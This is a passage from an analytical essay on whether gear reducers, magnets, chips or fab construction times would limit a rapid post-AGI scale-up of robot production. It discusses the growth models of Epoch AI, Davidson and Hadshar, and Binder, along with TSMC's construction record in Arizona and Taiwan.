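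That figure applies to newcomers, but existing manufacturers can move faster. Leaderdrive, a Chinese reducer maker also called Green Harmonic, is starting up a plant in Suzhou in 2026 that will make 500,000 units a year, which calypsoresearch calls the most concrete expansion in the industry. That is enough for about 36,000 robots a year, using calypsoresearch's figure of 14 reducers per Optimus. The German company Schaeffler has finished validation tests on strain-wave gearboxes for humanoids and plans series production in 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Schaeffler prévoit la production en série de réducteurs pour robots humanoïdes* (2026).

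Expansion on this scale makes the doubling and quadrupling believable. The 10- to 30-fold increase is harder to judge. Over three years, it requires 2.2- to 3.1-fold growth each year. American factories managed that with fighters and tanks, but here the makers of grinding machines would have to expand too.

Some analysts think other parts matter more. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, from March 2025, found that motors and gearboxes were "not in short supply". This fits Epoch AI's ceiling, since 16,000 humanoids would use only about 3% of the world's planetary reducers. SemiAnalysis worried instead about the strong permanent magnets in robot motors. China makes about 90% of them, and building high-volume production elsewhere would take 5–10 years.

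Epoch AI's method can't detect that kind of shortage, because it counts the world's output as a single pool. China could have plenty of magnets while American robot factories stood idle. McKinsey also lists magnets among the riskiest parts, and notes that Musk has blamed them for problems with Optimus production. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the two countries are racing, a magnet shortage could stop one country's robot build-out without affecting the other's.

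### Forecasts for 2030

If demand surges at the end of 2027, Epoch AI expects much of 2028 to go into building capacity, leaving about two years of fast production. It considers 1.5–3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on time. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

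In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. That is above Epoch AI's plausible range, and two years sooner. The scenario's robots may not all be humanoids, though, and other kinds are easier to make. Epoch AI's central estimate for four-legged robots at the end of 2030 is 8–15 million a year, and it thinks 100–200 million drones a year is achievable.

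Forecasts that don't assume a sudden surge are far lower. Morgan Stanley expects sales of 446,000 humanoids a year in China by 2030, excluding robots that makers keep for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The research firm Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, Fortune (2026) reported. Present reducer capacity could just about support Morgan Stanley's figure. So unless robots become much more useful, a lack of buyers may limit production before a shortage of gears does.

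### The missing chips, and robots that build robots

Epoch AI's report makes a good case that reducers would run short before motors or cameras, but it doesn't compare reducers with processors. Epoch AI's published tables include motion controllers but no AI processors or memory, and the report mentions chips as a possible limit only once, for drones. Its remark that reducers are not semiconductors suggests that chips could become the limit later, once reducer makers had expanded.

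McKinsey sees no shortage of computing parts. Most robot makers buy ready-made Nvidia modules and ordinary car-grade controllers, and their difficulty is combining these into a system that meets safety standards. TrendForce likewise expects humanoids to add little to memory demand in the short and medium term. Both judgements may be right for the tens or hundreds of thousands of robots that analysts now forecast. At ten million robots a year, whether chips run short depends on how many each robot needs and on demand from other buyers.

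Denain and Rivière also leave out superintelligent AI and robots that help build more robots. They expect such robots to shorten their timelines, but only after a few rounds of production. Others think growth could be much faster from the start. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimated in January 2025 that the world's car factories could be converted to make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Todd took the 135 billion kilograms of cars made each year, halved it to allow for losses in conversion, and divided by 80 kilograms per robot.

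This calculation, like the one in *AI 2027*, is about weight and includes little about suppliers. A billion of Epoch AI's example robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present output. One reader replied to Todd that the flow of materials and parts, rather than the factory, nearly always limits production, and expected the scale-up to take 20 years.

Todd later passed on a suggestion that the batteries would need ten times the world's lithium production. That looks too high. CSET gives 2–4 kilowatt-hours as typical for a humanoid's battery, so a billion humanoids would need 2–4 billion kilowatt-hours, one or two times the battery output that Epoch AI counted. Battery production would have to expand greatly, but far less than reducer production.

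A commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of Todd's essay, expected a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter argued that SpaceX already seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so supply problems must be easier to overcome than they look, and that an AI that could copy itself would have far more engineers than either company. This is a reason to expect faster expansion than Epoch AI projects, but it doesn't explain how billions of gears could be made in a year.

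Extra robot workers might not help much at first either. As Todd pointed out, there are already plenty of people to hire. Epoch AI's figure of at most 120,000 factory staff to build ten million humanoids a year supports this. AI could help more by designing robots that need fewer scarce parts. A robot with simple grippers instead of fingers would need far fewer reducers and motor-control chips, but it would still need a main processor.

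## The view that slow fabs delay rapid growth without preventing it

Todd asked how many robots the world's existing car factories could make. In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought asked what would happen next, once robots could do all physical work, including building more factories. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving studied the same question in 2026 using US government data. All three accept that factories take time to build. They conclude that this would delay rapid growth and slow it somewhat, but that an economy that can make its own robot workers could still double in size every year or two.

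### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar assume that factories use today's machines, with abundant AI to run them. Their first method is to estimate how long factories would take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. In 2022, American manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The note prints "billions", evidently by mistake.) If all that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years.

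The doubling time could be longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Human labour also makes up roughly half the cost of production, so the same output must also supply the robots that replace it. Automated factories could shorten the doubling time by running day and night, and better management by AI might cut it by a factor of two to four. Taking these corrections together, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

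Their second method starts from a single robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that never sleeps works three times as many hours, and they double that value, assuming that AI direction makes it as productive as the most productive people. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar raise the five-month estimate because the price of a robot includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that made it. If the owner normally spreads the factory's cost over ten years, a robot population that doubles every year has to cover that cost ten times as fast. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. These adjustments raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and excluding human office and design work from the robot's cost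 brings it back to about one year. They give this method less weight than the first.

A fab would hardly affect either calculation. The first averages over all manufacturing, from furniture to aircraft, and the second prices a finished robot at the current cost of its parts, with chips from fabs that already exist. The note's conclusion is more cautious than its headline and estimates that the first doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, while the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

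### Why growth would speed up, and where chips come in

The robots' growth rate would stay the same if they never improved and double if they became twice as easy to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the improvement from experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it the world has made. Halving the cost takes between 1 and 2.5 doublings of cumulative production in hardware industries and about three in the whole economy. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

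Suppose the number of robots doubles in the first year, and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, there are 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes about six weeks. Rats multiply that fast in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar use this comparison, among others, to argue that such speeds are physically possible.

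An experience curve describes cost, though, and a cheaper fab isn't necessarily faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the more general problem that some other kind of capital could hold everything else back if it improves more slowly than robots and nothing can substitute for it.

Two months before the note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, had set out how long the chip industry would take to respond to better AI. They describe three loops in which AI leads to more AI:

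| What AI improves | Main source of delay | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | 3 months |
| Chip technology | Getting new designs into fabs and making enough of the chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Building new fabs | Years |

A fab can start on a new design within weeks. The delay in the second row comes mostly from making chips in volume, since at recent growth rates Nvidia would need about a year to make as many AI chips as it has sold in total. A reader pointed out that better lithography machines often also need new fabs, which would take longer than months, and the authors agreed.

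The lag also depends on how much computing a company wants. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a small AI developer can rent processors almost at once, but the largest developers have to pay for new data centres and more fab capacity, which take several years to build.

Despite the long lag, Davidson and colleagues think the chip production loop is the most likely of the three loops to accelerate once AI and robots run all of it. They put the chance at about 80%, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs, and more than that if the robots also improve. Years of construction slow each round of growth but don't stop the next from being larger. The argument applies only once robots can do everything in the supply chain, from mining to running the fab, and Davidson and colleagues expect that to come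 last.

### A growth rate from input-output tables

Davidson and Hadshar worked with a few large totals, while Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, used input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Binder recounts in AI Frontiers that the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

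An economy with only one product shows how the tables give a growth rate. Suppose the product is machines. Making a dollar's worth of machines each year uses up 40 cents' worth of other machines and requires a dollar's worth of installed machines, of which 10 cents' worth wears out each year. That leaves 50 cents of every dollar produced to add to the stock, so the economy can grow at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year, doubling every 1.4 years.

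Binder does the same for 398 industries at once. If x lists the yearly output of each industry, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where A gives the inputs used up in production, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital each industry needs per dollar of output. The growth rate is g. Nothing goes to consumers or abroad. The equation has one solution in which every industry has positive output and all of them grow at the same rate, and that rate is the fastest the economy can sustain. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

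Workers don't appear in the equation because Binder assumes that machines have replaced them. He then adds the cost of a $30,000 body for each robot and enough data centre capacity to match a human brain. He uses an estimate that one eight-processor server can replace about 130 workers. The table gives his results as doubling times in years. "Around the clock" means plants staffed at all hours, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance.

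| Costs included | Plants run as now | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Also construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Also consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

In the economy that grows this fast, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and the share of electronics rises almost sixfold to 6.4%. Robots account for 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. These small shares are the main reason Binder doesn't expect robots or chips to hold back growth.

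By his own figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth significantly, though he wrote in AI Frontiers that it would not. With plants running around the clock, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, or about 70%, if a robot costs ten times as much and needs ten times the computing. The economy would still grow far faster than any has before.

### What a construction lag does to growth

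The lag equation, g = r × e^(−gL), shows why waiting costs so much when growth is fast. If each unit of capital can build one new unit a year (r = 1), growth depends on the lag L as follows:

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years |

A three-year lag almost triples the doubling time, to two years, but growth is still very fast by ordinary standards. However, the equation applies the same lag to all capital, even though a warehouse takes less time to build than a fab. If only a twentieth of the capital takes three years to build and the rest is ready immediately, the doubling time is just under one year.

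But builders can only reach this result by starting fabs early. In that example, the economy grows about 8.7-fold in the three years it takes to build a fab, so builders must size each fab for the economy of three years later. In steady growth, this means fabs take a larger share of investment. At the beginning, however, nobody has started those fabs, so no amount of money can produce their chips for the first three years.

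Binder assigns one lag to structures and another to all other capital, and raises the cost of each good according to how long it sits idle. With plants running around the clock, a one-year lag on structures lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.2 years. A two-year lag lengthens it to 1.4 years, and adding a six-month lag on equipment brings it to 1.5 years.

The headline results use average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout construction, so Binder counts the average wait as about half the building time, and six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. By this rule, a fab that took Blaschitz's 38 months would have an average wait of around 19 months, or somewhat less because the expensive tools go in late. The average wait measures how long money is tied up. The first chips take longer, because a half-finished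 fab makes none.

In Part 3 of the series, Binder gave each industry its own lag, including extra time for commissioning fabs, and found a growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the 0.63 from the simpler method. In his scenario with advanced AI, permits take no time and most production cycles shorten to a third of their length. Wafers for advanced chips would then pass through the fab in about 30 days instead of 90, which the Samsung engineer would dispute. Binder also leaves out order backlogs, because a queue for a machine isn't part of the time needed to build one. This is sensible for an economy that has had time to adjust, but a company that wants a lithography machine next year would still have to wait in the queue.

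### Getting from the present economy to the fast one

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy has too few machine makers and too many shops and offices. Part 2 covers the transition. Binder imagines a planner who puts every spare resource into growth while keeping consumption at its current level. Binder measures progress by the supply of electricity and other utilities, since everything else needs them and they are slow to expand.

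With plants running around the clock and no construction lag, utilities double in 2.4 years. A six-month lag on all capital raises this to 4.1 years, and a one-year lag raises it to 5.6. The one-year lag adds more than three years to the first doubling because the planner has to build the factories that make machines before building what the machines are for. The second doubling is much faster, taking about two years with the six-month lag.

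In this view, the delay can be several times as long as the lag. Binder's preferred estimate for the first doubling is about four years, and he finds that it can't happen within two years even with no lag. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which he notes is broadly in line with Epoch AI's range for 2030. Neither figure includes a check on whether fabs could supply the chips.

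### Payback times, and why energy came out tightest

In Part 4, Binder asks how much faster an economy could grow with better technology, and begins by looking for the industry that limits growth most. For each industry, Binder calculates a payback time, which is how long the industry's capital would take to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace that capital. The amount required includes indirect needs. For example, a steel mill needs steel for its frame, its machines, and the machine tools that made those machines.

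The payback time sets an upper limit on growth. If building a power plant and its supply chain used as much electricity as the plant generates in two years, power supply could not grow at a rate above 0.5 a year, even if all electricity went into building more plants.

| Industry | Payback time now | With solar power instead of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
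| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Energy is the tightest limit on growth in both columns. The gap between energy and the other industries is widest with solar power, because making panels takes a lot of energy and a panel needs about a year to return it. Power supply alone would then limit growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the 0.48 that Binder finds for that economy as a whole. With today's fuels, no single industry dominates as much. Making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then become the limit.

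The ten-day payback time for computing covers the services that data centres sell, and means that making more computing uses up very little computing. It measures amounts and doesn't include the time it takes to build a fab. When that construction lag is long, making production more efficient helps surprisingly little. A payback time of ten days gives an r of about 36, so without any lag computing could double every week. With the same r and a two-year lag, the lag equation gives a doubling time of more than five months.

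Binder then designs a solar grid meant to copy itself quickly, with panels of thin plastic film that need to last only a year. A version with batteries and 1,000 km power lines could double in about 16 days, counting the factories that make the parts and the time it takes to build them. Even this grid needs chips, because every hectare of panels has a converter to raise the voltage, and the converter needs power switches. Binder chooses ordinary silicon for the switches because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly. Using ordinary silicon makes the converter's magnetic core much heavier.

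This shows how an engineer can design around a slow kind of chip, but the plant that makes the silicon switches is still one of the slowest parts of the system. Although these switches are simple chips, the plant has to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy spent building it, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell. Binder writes at the end of Part 4 that vehicles, robots and silicon chips have much longer supply chains than energy and could plausibly limit growth more, though he finds them harder to estimate from first principles.

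### Whether the tables could reveal a chip shortage

American tables from 2017 can't show a shortage of ASML's machines, because the industry had barely started to depend on EUV by then. Chipmakers began using it in volume production only around 2019. Binder also assumes that foreign trade stays at its present level during the transition, so any extra lithography machines have to come from American machinery makers at the average cost of such machinery. In the model, those companies can supply the machines, but no American company actually makes an EUV machine.

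Binder divides the economy into 398 industries, but the government reports capital for only about 70 broad groups, so he gives each industry the figure for its group. He therefore treats a fab as needing no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics maker, including companies that mostly assemble bought-in parts. Chips enter more directly in the data centres, where they make up about 49% of the capital. Binder's robots carry no computer because he puts their AI in the data centre, but ordinary electronics still account for almost a third of the inputs to a robot body.

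Averaging can hide a shortage of an input that nothing can replace. Input-output models assume that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so a shortage of any input limits production, but they treat a whole category of goods as one input. Suppose machinery consists of $99 million of ordinary machines, whose makers can double their output in a year, and $1 million of one special machine, whose maker can increase output by only 20%. Machinery as a whole grows by 99%, but if every fab needs both kinds in the same proportion, the number of new fabs grows by only 20%.

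By Patel's figures, the EUV machines needed to make the processors for a $50 billion data centre cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% as much. Their low relative cost doesn't remove the constraint, since the data centre can't get its processors without them. It does mean that buyers could pay far more to have the machines sooner, though more money might not speed up delivery.

Binder has some evidence that averaging industries together does not inflate his growth rate. His calculation for the United States gave a growth rate with free labour of 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. The datasets differ a little, but finer detail seems to have revealed more quick industries than slow ones. He also found similar rates in other rich countries. However, none of these tables is nearly detailed enough to separate out a single type of machine, and the trend might not continue at that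 level of detail.

When a reader suggested that doubling leading-edge chip production every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, he replied, posting as djbinder, that growth from today's stock of factories is a different question from growth in an economy arranged for speed. He didn't see how chips could be the bottleneck in an economy arranged for speed, since they are a small share of capital and builders can make up for longer waits by expanding the industry more. He also doubted that chips would be the bottleneck when starting from today's factories, but he had not looked into that case in detail and said he might be missing a chip bottleneck because chips were "hidden within a larger sector".

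In his figures, he assumed that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain is thought to need. If it needed a thousand times more, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he expected the slowdown to pass quickly as AI became cheaper to run.

The reader wasn't persuaded, and thought chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first. The reader thought the answer depended entirely on whether a great deal of money could rapidly expand a very complicated industry with long lead times. Someone else suggested considering leading-edge chips separately, since older chips might be much easier to scale up.

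Binder's answer works well for the long run. Nothing in his calculation, or in what is known about fabs, suggests that lithography machines take so much steel, energy or labour that an economy couldn't eventually make thousands of them. His answer is much weaker for the first few years, when the number of machines depends on what one company and its suppliers have already prepared for. Davidson and Hadshar respond to worries about raw materials by arguing that past shortages never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or learned to use less. The same may be true of chips, as Binder's silicon switches suggest, but switching to other chips requires new designs and tests, which also take time.

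Vasco Grilo reposted the Forethought interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems fair, since a maximum growth rate describes what could be achieved with perfect coordination and nearly everything reinvested. Binder argues that countries and companies competing with one another would reinvest most of their output anyway.

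Binder and the Samsung engineer disagree less about the next two or three years than their growth rates suggest. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer forecasts that chip output will grow by about 9% a year with AI and robots, while Binder describes an economy that eventually grows by more than half each year. But the engineer looks only two to three years ahead, and Binder agrees that the economy could not double in the first two. They differ on whether investors would spend those years starting many times more fabs than they plan to now. If investors did, the engineer's forecast could be right until about the third year and far too low after that.

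### Where the three views part

People who expect chips to limit the speed of growth think a fab takes years to build even when builders rush, while Binder's headline figures allow about a year for an ordinary factory. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long fabs take to build, and on whether mature-node fabs are quicker than leading-edge ones. The number of chips per robot matters just as much, because it could determine whether gears or processors run out first. Musk, Epoch AI and Binder all reach their conclusions without a full count of those chips.

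If robot makers could get enough of the chips that now go into phones, cars and data centres, the first few million robots might need no new fabs, and these chips would supply robot production for part of the time new fabs take to build. After that, the three views depend on how far money, AI and the robots themselves could speed up fab construction.

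## How long a leading-edge fab takes, and TSMC's record in Arizona

An average fab takes a little under two years from the start of construction to the start of production. Including permits and design beforehand and the ramp to full capacity afterward can double that. Recent leading-edge fabs have mostly been slower than average, and TSMC's first one in Arizona took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production.

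### What the averages include

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a paper for the research centre CSET, uses an industry database to measure construction times for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or just over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The table gives the average for each region, and for very large fabs able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month.

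| Region | All new-site fabs (days) | Very large fabs (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 666 |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 731 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 655 |
| Americas | 736 | – |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 |

A fab's size makes surprisingly little difference to its construction time. Very large fabs took one and a half to three months longer than average in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but up to two months less in China and Southeast Asia. Builders can presumably put more people on a bigger site and work on several halls at once. Outside China, though, each of these averages comes from only four to seven fabs.

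The 736-day figure covers the whole of the Americas, though people often quote it as the US figure, as TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) did. For the United States alone, VerWey found that the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days, about two and a half years, in the 2010s. Over the same period, the number of new US fabs fell from 55 a decade to 22.

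Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642 days, although its chipmakers were moving to much more advanced chips in those years. So more difficult chipmaking can't be the whole reason American fabs became slower to build. VerWey blames permits for part of the slowdown, but permits granted before construction can't lengthen a build time measured from the start of construction. Lack of practice may also matter, since China built 95 new fabs in the 2010s and its contractors had far more chances to learn.

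These averages are only a rough guide to leading-edge fabs. VerWey didn't separate the fabs by node, so a 1991 plant making simple chips counts as much as a 2018 plant making phone processors. EUV came so late in the period that very few of the 635 fabs can have used it. The data also leave out extensions to existing sites, and TSMC and Samsung often add capacity that way.

The count excludes permits and site preparation, which VerWey thinks would bring the average to more than two years, and it stops at first production, before output ramps up. It also includes only fabs that were producing by December 2020, so a fab begun in 2018 counts if it took two years but not if it took four. The averages for the 2010s are therefore probably somewhat too low. The count also omits projects that companies abandoned.

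### What builders and chipmakers say

Blaschitz's figure of 38 months for an American fab includes permits and design. That is about eight months longer than VerWey's American average for the 2010s, a plausible length for the extra stages, so the two figures roughly agree. Blaschitz put European fabs at 34 months, according to Semiconductor Digest.

His figure of 20 months for Taiwan is harder to use because it describes one American-owned fab that he chose as an example. It probably leaves out permits and design, since construction alone averaged 21 months in Taiwan in the 2010s. If so, his conclusion that a Western fab takes twice as long rests on figures that cover different stages of a project. VerWey's averages for the 2010s cover the same stages in both countries, and they show American fabs taking 43% longer.

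Blaschitz thinks experience is one of the main reasons for the gap. Taiwanese crews build fabs so often that they can work from drawings that leave out about half of what a Western contractor would need. Their suppliers are also very good. A company that moves to a new country can bring its designs and some of its engineers, but it has to find most of the construction workers and many of the suppliers there.

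In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. That makes three to five years from the start of construction to full output. Wei was answering a question about new competitors, including Musk's Terafab, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty.

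But TSMC plans its own spending around the same delay. In its January earnings call, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it would invest $52–56 billion in 2026. Wei expected this money to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with most of the new supply coming in 2028 and 2029.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei also gave a longer figure of five to seven years for A14, the node after 2 nm. This includes developing the process, building the capacity and ramping it up. The figure applies to a company starting a new node from nothing, but one that only wants more chips on an existing node can skip the development.

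TSMC's newest fabs in Taiwan took about three years, the upper end of Wei's two to three years. Construction of the first two 2 nm fabs began in October 2022, according to SemiWiki, a chip industry website. TSMC began installing machines in one of them in March 2024 and in the other that November. It says volume production started at both sites in the last quarter of 2025. Three years is far longer than Taiwan's 21-month average, but these were the first fabs on a new node, so some of the time may have gone into finishing the 2 nm process.

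Another fab on an older node could be much quicker. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. TSMC already makes 3 nm chips in Tainan, so it has a working process to copy and experienced staff nearby. It may also have started preparing the site before the announcement, and the production date is still a target.

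### The dates in Arizona

TSMC has begun building five fabs on the northern edge of Phoenix since 2021. The table gives the main dates for each. A dash marks a stage that has not happened yet or has no clear public date.

| Fab | Announced | Ground-breaking | Building complete | Tool move-in | Volume production | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | May 2020 | 2021 (as planned) | – | December 2022 | Last quarter of 2024 | – |
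| Second (3 nm) | December 2022 | By December 2022 | By July 2025 | During 2026 | Target: third quarter of 2027 | – |
| Third (2 nm and A16) | By April 2024 | April 2025 | – | – | Target: by the end of the decade | – |
| Fourth | 2025 | Early work by April 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Fifth | 2025 | 4 December 2026 | – | – | – | – |

TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona fab as a 5 nm plant with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. It planned to start building in 2021 and producing in 2024. When the first machines arrived in December 2022, TSMC (2022) still expected production in 2024, but on a 4 nm process. In July 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, moved the date to 2025, telling investors that the company didn't have enough workers skilled in installing chipmaking equipment.

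The fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, the year TSMC had originally named, although TrendForce had reported a one-year delay that February. If builders started in 2021 as planned, construction and qualification took between 33 months and four years, longer than the American average of 30 months.

Nearly two years of that time passed between the arrival of the first machines and volume production. The same stage took about a year at one of the 2 nm fabs in Taiwan and about 20 months at the other, even though both were introducing a new process. The longer time in Arizona fits Liu's explanation that TSMC was short of skilled installers.

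Once the fab was running, its yield was almost equal to Taiwan's, Wei said in January 2026. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The original plan spread $12 billion over 2021 to 2029, so TSMC evidently expected to keep investing in the fab for years after its first chips.

When TSMC announced in December 2022 that it had started building its second Arizona fab, it was aiming for production in 2026. It later moved the date to 2028. In January 2026, it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for more chips, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. By October, according to 张, the target was the third quarter of 2027.

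The building was complete by July 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chipmaker completes second Arizona facility* (2025). That was about 31 months after TSMC announced the start of work. TSMC had not yet begun moving in tools in January 2026, but was doing so by October. The first production machines therefore arrived between six and 15 months after the building was finished. Crews may have spent part of that time fitting out the cleanroom, since a company can call a building complete when only the structure is finished.

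TSMC hasn't explained the wait in detail, but waiting makes economic sense. The machines cost several times as much as the building, and they lose value whether or not they are making chips. An owner that isn't sure of its orders can put up the building first and buy the machines later. This makes the whole project look slow, but it lets the owner add capacity quickly if demand rises.

If the fab meets its new target, it will have taken more than four and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. That is longer than the first fab took, even though TSMC had learned a great deal from building that one next door. Production would still start about a year later than originally planned, so the acceleration in 2026 has recovered only some of the lost time.

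TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab on 29 April 2025, several months earlier than planned. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025) reported that the company had been talking to the US government about faster permits, and that work could start once it received an air permit. That July, Wei said TSMC was speeding up the second and third fabs "by several quarters", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The public target for volume production at the third fab is still no more specific than "by the end of the decade".

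In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits to build the fourth fab. By April, it had started early construction on that fab and on its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December. GeekRadar noted that the announcement gave no production date.

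TSMC plans to build more fabs in Arizona. In July 2026, it added $100 billion to its planned investment there, bringing the total to $265 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) put the number of advanced fabs at between six and more than ten. Wei told investors that TSMC had a plan for spending the extra money but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers.

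### Why the dates moved

Most of the known causes of delay in Arizona are problems that a company can reduce with practice. TSMC was short of skilled installers, had never built a fab of this kind in the United States, and had to wait for permits. In April 2026, Wei said that TSMC had gained a lot of experience in Arizona and was much more confident than a year earlier that it could make good progress there.

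Customer demand seems to have mattered even more. TSMC pushed back the second fab before AI companies had taken up nearly all of its leading-edge capacity, and brought it forward once they had. By January 2026, cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity, and Wei said they had told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck, ahead of electricity. TSMC responded by speeding up fabs in Taiwan and Arizona and buying a second large plot of land in Phoenix. In July, it raised its 2026 spending again, to $60–64 billion.

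The Arizona dates partly reflect when TSMC wanted the chips, and a company in a greater hurry could probably have built the same fabs faster. But the second fab suggests how much time a company can save by rushing once a project is under way. With a finished building, a proven process, plenty of money and customers who wanted every wafer, TSMC brought volume production forward from 2028 to the third quarter of 2027, a gain of three to 17 months depending on when in 2028 the fab would have opened.

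TSMC isn't building as fast as its customers would like, either. Wei told investors in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If every AI company expects to win the same business, their combined orders will be too high. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, and checks its customers' progress on data centres so that its chips won't end up in storage. This caution is reasonable, because TSMC has to pay for a fab's machines even if the fab opens during a slump, but it means TSMC will probably build too little if demand surges.

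TSMC can also make more chips without building a new fab. It is moving 5 nm machines to 3 nm production, sharing work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, and getting more wafers out of its existing machines. In January, Wei described higher productivity as the company's main short-term way to increase output in 2026 and 2027. These measures help sooner than construction, but moving machines from 5 nm to 3 nm reduces 5 nm capacity.

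### Intel and Samsung

Other chipmakers have had similar trouble in the United States. Intel broke ground on two new fabs in Arizona in September 2021. By October 2025, it had started mass production there on 18A, its most advanced process, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. That took about four years, roughly as long as TSMC's first fab, although Intel had made chips in Arizona for decades. TSMC therefore can't have been slow only because it was new to the state. Intel was also introducing a new process, which may have added to its time.

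Intel's Ohio project has been delayed much longer. Intel first planned to open it in 2025, and by February 2024 had moved the date to the end of 2026, TrendForce reported. In February 2025, Intel postponed the opening again, to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to time the fab's start to its business needs and demand.

By early 2024, the schedule for Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, had slipped to 2025. TrendForce attributed the delay to a lack of government subsidies. The contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip later gave the fab a large customer.

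The Ohio and Taylor projects show how unreliable an announced opening date can be. A forecast that adds up all the fabs companies have promised for a given year will usually be too high, because some owners will run short of money or customers and slow down. The two projects are weak evidence of how fast a fab can be built, because both owners had reasons to wait and Intel chose to.

### Leading-edge supply before 2030

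The fifth Arizona fab is a useful test case because its construction has just begun. The table shows when it would start volume production if TSMC built it at each of the speeds described above.

| Pace | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's average in the 2010s | September 2028 |
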